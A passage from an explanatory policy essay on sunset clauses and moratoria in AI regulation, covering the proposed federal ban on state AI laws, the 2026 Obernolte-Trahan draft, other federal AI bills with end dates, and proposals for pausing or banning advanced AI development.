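| France's video trial | End of 2027 | Renewed early and wider, to the end of 2030 |

If legislators did nothing, police in California would gain new freedom, while police in France would lose a power. The result favoured police use of AI in both places. That fits the view that organised interests matter more than which outcome is the default, though two cases could easily agree by chance.

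### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Congress has spent more time debating a moratorium that would restrict governments than one that would restrict AI companies. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill with a pre-emption clause that would bar states and local governments for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI.

Because the clause barred enforcement, states could have kept their AI laws and enforced them again when the ten years ended, unless Congress extended the ban. They could also have passed new laws during the ban that took effect when it expired. But few legislators would have put much effort into a law that nobody could enforce for years, so in 2035 many states would probably have had only rules written for much older AI systems.

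In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to federal money for broadband, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. In late June, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version. It exempted some laws, including those protecting children and people's likenesses, as long as they did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

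The ban was less unpopular than that vote suggests. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, supporters expected to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The episode still shows that a shorter term may not be enough to save a measure. Halving the ban from ten years to five did not win over its critics, and Blackburn withdrew over whether the exceptions would protect children and artists.

### Would such a ban end on time?

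Supporters say the ban would give Congress time to write national rules. Companies would not have to follow many different state laws in the meantime, and states could regulate again if Congress failed to act. Cruz pointed to the 1998 moratorium on internet access taxes as a model. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" for AI, borrowing the idea from internet and spaceflight policy.

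Both precedents support the critics more, since Congress made the internet ban permanent and has extended the spaceflight one to more than 23 years. The beneficiaries of an AI ban would be at least as well organised. Technology companies would have designed their products to operate without state rules, and could warn of disruption if dozens of state laws came back into force at once.

States would resist harder than they did over internet taxes. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and Washington, D.C., including two Republicans, opposed another federal attempt to override state AI laws. Members of Congress who voted to keep the ban might also be blamed for harm from AI that a state law could have prevented. Opposition this broad makes a lapse more plausible than the two precedents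 suggest, particularly if renewal needed 60 votes in the Senate.

Some critics thought the ban would have done too much harm even if it had ended on time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2025 that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban, and asked for a national transparency standard. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) objects that the clause offered no federal oversight to replace the state laws and would have stopped states from testing different rules. Congress could have learned little about which state rules worked if states had enforced almost none of them for ten years.

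The White House has also tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered too burdensome. The order has no expiry date, so it stays in force until a president revokes it or a court blocks it.

### The three-year draft of June 2026

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that paired a three-year limit on state laws with new duties for AI companies. Under the draft, Broadband Breakfast reports, states could still regulate how people use AI, but not how companies build it. Developers that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and let licensed independent auditors check their compliance with those plans every six months. Companies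 that failed to comply could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The limit on state laws and the transparency and audit duties would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress did nothing, states could again regulate how companies build AI, and companies would no longer face the federal audits. Legislators who valued the audits could therefore demand stronger ones in return for extending the limit on states, and those who valued the limit could demand weaker audits in return for renewing them.

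Giving the limit on states and the audits the same expiry date does not force Congress to treat them alike. A later Congress could make the limit permanent and let the audits lapse. An earlier Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions permanent and left others with an end date. Safety advocates would be best protected if they still had enough votes to block a bill that renewed only the limit. If they blocked it, the limit would lapse too, and they could seek state laws instead.

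Three years is also a short time to judge an audit system. With an audit every six months, each company would have at most six before the expiry date, and probably fewer, because the government would first have to license auditors. Congress would need to start negotiating well before the last results came in. A ten-year ban would avoid that rush, but states would have to wait much longer if the policy turned out badly.

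Congress has not enacted the draft. Trahan's support put her at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI plans. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

### Other federal bills with end dates

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would bar developers from releasing the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and companies could then release systems without federal testing. However, the bill would also require officials to propose a permanent system of oversight within about a year. If Congress adopted that proposal, the programme's end date would hardly matter.

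Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies ask for exemptions from federal rules that got in the way of their products. An exemption would last two years, and officials could renew it without a vote in Congress, up to a total of ten years. The two-year limit therefore resembles the yearly limit on national emergencies more than a sunset clause in a statute. When the last renewal expired, the company would have to follow the ordinary rules, unless Congress had changed them.

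Both bills will die when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

### Proposals for an AI pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published the best-known proposal for a temporary AI pause. Its open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories should use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, the letter said.

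No government imposed the moratorium, and the leading laboratories kept training larger models, so the letter provides no evidence about whether an AI pause would end on time. It also set no end date, because six months was a minimum and the letter did not specify who would decide when to resume.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a much longer pause. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for 20 years while countries set up institutions to control it. Such a pause would outlast most of the governments that agreed to it. Supporters would need to win fewer renewals than with a series of short pauses, but opponents would have more reason to attack the pause early, since they would otherwise have to wait two decades for it to expire.

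In October 2025, the same institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that companies could develop superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so.

| Proposal | End date | Who could extend it | What would apply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws | After ten years, later five | Congress | States could enforce their AI laws |
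| Obernolte-Trahan draft | After three years | Congress | States could regulate AI development, federal audits would end |
| Risk Evaluation Act | After seven years | Congress | No federal testing programme |
| SANDBOX Act exemptions | After two years, or ten with renewals | Federal officials | Ordinary federal rules |
| 2023 open letter | After at least six months | Not stated | Training under shared safety rules |
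| 2025 superintelligence statement | When science and the public support development | Not stated | Development could begin |

The statement calls for a policy but is not a draft law, so it leaves out details a statute would need. A poll could measure public support, if legislators chose the question and the level of support in advance. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, because someone has to choose the scientists and decide how many may disagree. Whoever made those choices could end the ban early or keep it permanently. Gangur's hypothetical law, which ends when it no longer serves the public interest, has the same flaw.
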